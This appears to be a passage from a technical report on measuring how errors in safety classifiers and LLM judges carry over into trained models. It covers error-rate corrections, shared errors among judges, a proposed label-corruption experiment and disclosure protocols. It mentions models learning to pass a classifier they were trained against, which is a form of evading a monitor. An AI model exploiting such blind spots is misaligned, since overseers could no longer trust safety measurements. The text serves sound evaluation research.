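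The next check measures harm on new prompts, using a judge that played no part in training or in filtering the data. If the developer samples many responses per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure when any response is flagged, false flags add up. A judge with a = 0.12 and independent errors would flag at least one of ten safe responses 72% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a prompt, looked the most successful but had the lowest success rate once the researchers adjusted for the share of flags that people had confirmed. A developer should therefore report harm per response as well as per prompt.

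The developer next compares results by category, because an average can hide large changes. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while their average scores stayed flat or rose. Detecting small changes requires large samples, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 2% to 4% in one category, a developer needs about 1,140 responses in that category before training and as many after it. Collecting that many is practical for only a few categories, so the developer should choose those where the classifier is known to be weak.

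People should read a random sample of the responses that the training classifier passed with confidence, since only they can find harm that every automatic judge misses. A second judge can divide the sample into responses it flags and responses it passes. In an invented example, it flags 300 of 10,000 confident passes, and people label 150 of those and 150 of the rest. They find 20 harmful responses in the first group, which implies about 40 among the 300. They find none in the second, but the 95% interval still allows a rate of up to 2.4%, or about 236 harmful responses among the other 9,700. Labelling 1,000 responses from the second group and again finding none would lower that limit to about 36.

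The second group may contain very few harmful responses. In the human audit by Lee and colleagues, an estimated 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe were harmful.

### Correcting the observed flag rate

A judge's errors make its flag rate differ from the true rate of harm. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction. If q is the true share of unsafe responses, the judge correctly flags a share (1 − b)q of all responses and wrongly flags a share a(1 − q), so

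observed flag rate = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

Solving for q gives

true rate = (observed flag rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

The values of a and b must be those of the judge that produced the flags. The correction fails when J = 0 because its denominator is zero.

On the JailbreakBench sample, Llama Guard 3 has a false positive rate of a = 0.12 and a false negative rate of b = 0.04. If it flags 14% of a model's responses, the estimated true rate of harmful responses is 0.02/0.84, or about 2.4%, and about five in six flags are false.

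If the classifier flags only 5%, the formula gives an impossible −8.3%, because even a perfectly safe model should have had 12% of its responses flagged. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. After training, the likely reason is that the model has learned to avoid wording that causes false flags, so the rates have changed since the developer measured them. But the original estimate of a may also have been too high, since it came from only 50 safe responses and its 95% interval runs from 4.5% to 24%. Estimating a from several thousand responses would practically rule out chance as the explanation.

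A plausible estimate doesn't show that the error rates have stayed the same. Suppose that after training, a is 0.10, b is 0.50 and 10% of responses are unsafe. The judge wrongly flags 9% of all responses and correctly flags 5%, for a total of 14%. Using the old error rates, the developer would again estimate that 2.4% of responses are unsafe, less than a quarter of the true figure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates. A developer who compares a model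 before and after training, using error rates measured only once, risks the same mistake.

The correction does allow for a change in the base rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it remains valid when the test responses contain more or less harm than those used to measure the judge, as long as a and b are the same. They also give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

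[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + q² · b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed flag rate among n responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people labelled to measure a and b. With p = 0.14, n = 10,000 and 50 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 2.4% runs from zero to about 13%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating a.

When harm is rare, having people label the trained model's responses directly takes fewer labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction. To estimate a rate of 2.4% to within one percentage point, a developer needs about 900 direct labels. The correction would need about 5,500 labelled safe responses to measure a, even with unlimited classifier flags. With these error rates, the correction needs fewer labels than direct labelling only if between 16% and 94% of responses are unsafe.

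Fiedler recommends a method that combines the two sources:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (flag rate for all responses − flag rate in the sample)

The best weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. In this example it is about 0.16, and using the flags reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful on harmful prompts, where harm may be common, and as a warning when it gives a negative estimate.

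### How far judges share errors

A second judge is most useful if it errs on different responses from the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

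effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this formula gives 2.18 votes. For two judges it gives 1.44, so the second judge adds less than half a vote.

The majority verdict was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies.

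Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and the best single judge was right more often than the majority (95.5% against 92.7%).

Kohli didn't test safety verdicts, but Lee and colleagues found the same problem in them. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 and WildGuard 16. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed only 11% of harmful responses overall, so it would have passed about three of the 30 if its errors had been independent of Jev's. Suppose that after training against Jev, 3% of a model's responses are harmful and Jev confidently passes all of them. Llama Guard 3 would then flag at most about half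 of them, or 1.5% of all responses. Correcting for its 11% overall miss rate would raise the estimate to only 1.7%, although 3% are harmful. To use a second judge, a developer therefore needs its miss rate on the harmful responses that the training classifier passed, rather than its overall miss rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges shared errors. On responses that every other judge had misjudged, three judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Some of this overlap could come from mistaken human labels, which would make all the judges look wrong together.

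Better ways of combining verdicts may help somewhat. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models causes of error that judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that this beats majority voting on most benchmarks. In Kohli's tests, however, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a response is safe. Disagreement is more useful because people can use it to decide which responses to read first.

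### An experiment to measure carry-over

These checks can find faults in a model, but they can't show how many came from the classifier's errors. To measure that, a developer could train the same model many times, changing only the errors in its safety labels.

The experiment would start with a large set of responses that people had labelled carefully. The researchers would then corrupt copies of the labels so that a share a of the safe responses was labelled unsafe and a share b of the unsafe responses was labelled safe. If a and b could each be 0, 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, for example, there would be 15 combinations with errors. The researchers would make two versions of each. In the random version, they would choose the responses to mislabel at random. In the content-dependent version, they would mislabel all the safe responses on some subjects and all the unsafe responses on others, choosing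 enough subjects to reach the shares a and b. The two versions would have the same error rates and differ only in the pattern of the errors.

The researchers would build preference pairs only after corrupting the labels. Flipping finished pairs would leave out the spurious pairs that a real classifier creates. They would also cut every dataset to the same number of pairs, because a and b affect how many survive. After training, people would label the models' responses to new prompts. For both refusals of harmless prompts and harmful responses,

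carry-over = rate with corrupted labels − rate with trusted labels

The researchers would calculate this separately for the subjects with wrong labels and for all others to see whether the errors had spread. If the theory is right, random errors should have little effect until J is close to zero, while content-dependent errors should change the results for the affected subjects even at a = 0.05. Adding a model trained on a real classifier's verdicts would show how well the artificial errors predict real ones.

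With five runs for each condition, including the one with trusted labels, the experiment needs 155 runs. Even then, if refusal rates typically vary by ten points between identical runs, comparing two conditions would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Fitting a smooth trend across the whole grid would make better use of the runs than comparing conditions in pairs.

Reinforcement learning is harder to test this way because the model keeps writing new responses and people can't label them all. The researchers would need to use a stronger judge's labels in place of the true ones, and would have to check those labels too.

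Published studies cover parts of this grid, mostly for mathematics and code.

| Study | Training | Random errors | Content-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | GRPO, code | a and b varied separately | – |
| Egashira and colleagues | GRPO variant, arithmetic | a or b | Rejected formats and languages (a); trigger words and near-misses (b) |
| Lv and colleagues | PPO, mathematics | All rewards for a question reversed | – |
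| Plesner and colleagues | GRPO, code | Results reversed for groups, responses or tests | – |
| Cai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | a and b | Rejected answer formats (a) |
| Zhu and Kang | GRPO, mathematics | – | The model's own wrong answers used as reference answers |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO, summaries and dialogue | Pairs flipped | Errors mainly on close pairs |
| Kim and Kim | Supervised, safety | – | Stock refusals tied to a keyword |

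None of the eight studies varied a and b separately in safety labels. Rad and colleagues come closest to covering the random half of the grid, and Egashira and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of error. Only Kim and Kim worked on safety, and their keyword experiment changed the wording of refusals of harmful requests but did not mislabel any safe responses.

### What to disclose

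Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models on a verifier's rewards. Most of it applies equally to safety classifiers, and the table's last column gives a version adapted for them.

| Theme | What the protocol asks for | For a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Identity, version and settings; the evaluation judge separately | Written policy, threshold and treatment of "controversial" verdicts |
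| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; the structure of the errors; tests with misleading inputs | a and b by subject and language; harmful responses that begin with a refusal |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between runs | Human labels on samples from several stages; how verdicts became pairs or rewards |
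| Evaluation | More than one model family; a run with random rewards; results by category | Refusals of harmless prompts; harm according to another judge; a human audit of confident passes |
| Data | Audited reference labels; published verdicts and code | Number of trusted labels and how often labellers agreed; numbers of pairs kept and dropped |

A report should also say whether "positive" means flagged or approved.

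Under Fiedler's checklist, anyone reporting a judge's results should also say whether they have corrected the rates and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. A comparison between models needs a separate J for each model and an interval for the difference. If J is low or differs widely between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

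The version number matters because developers update commercial judges. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of verdicts in every dataset, and confident misses on WildGuardTest's harmful prompts fell only from 30 to 29.
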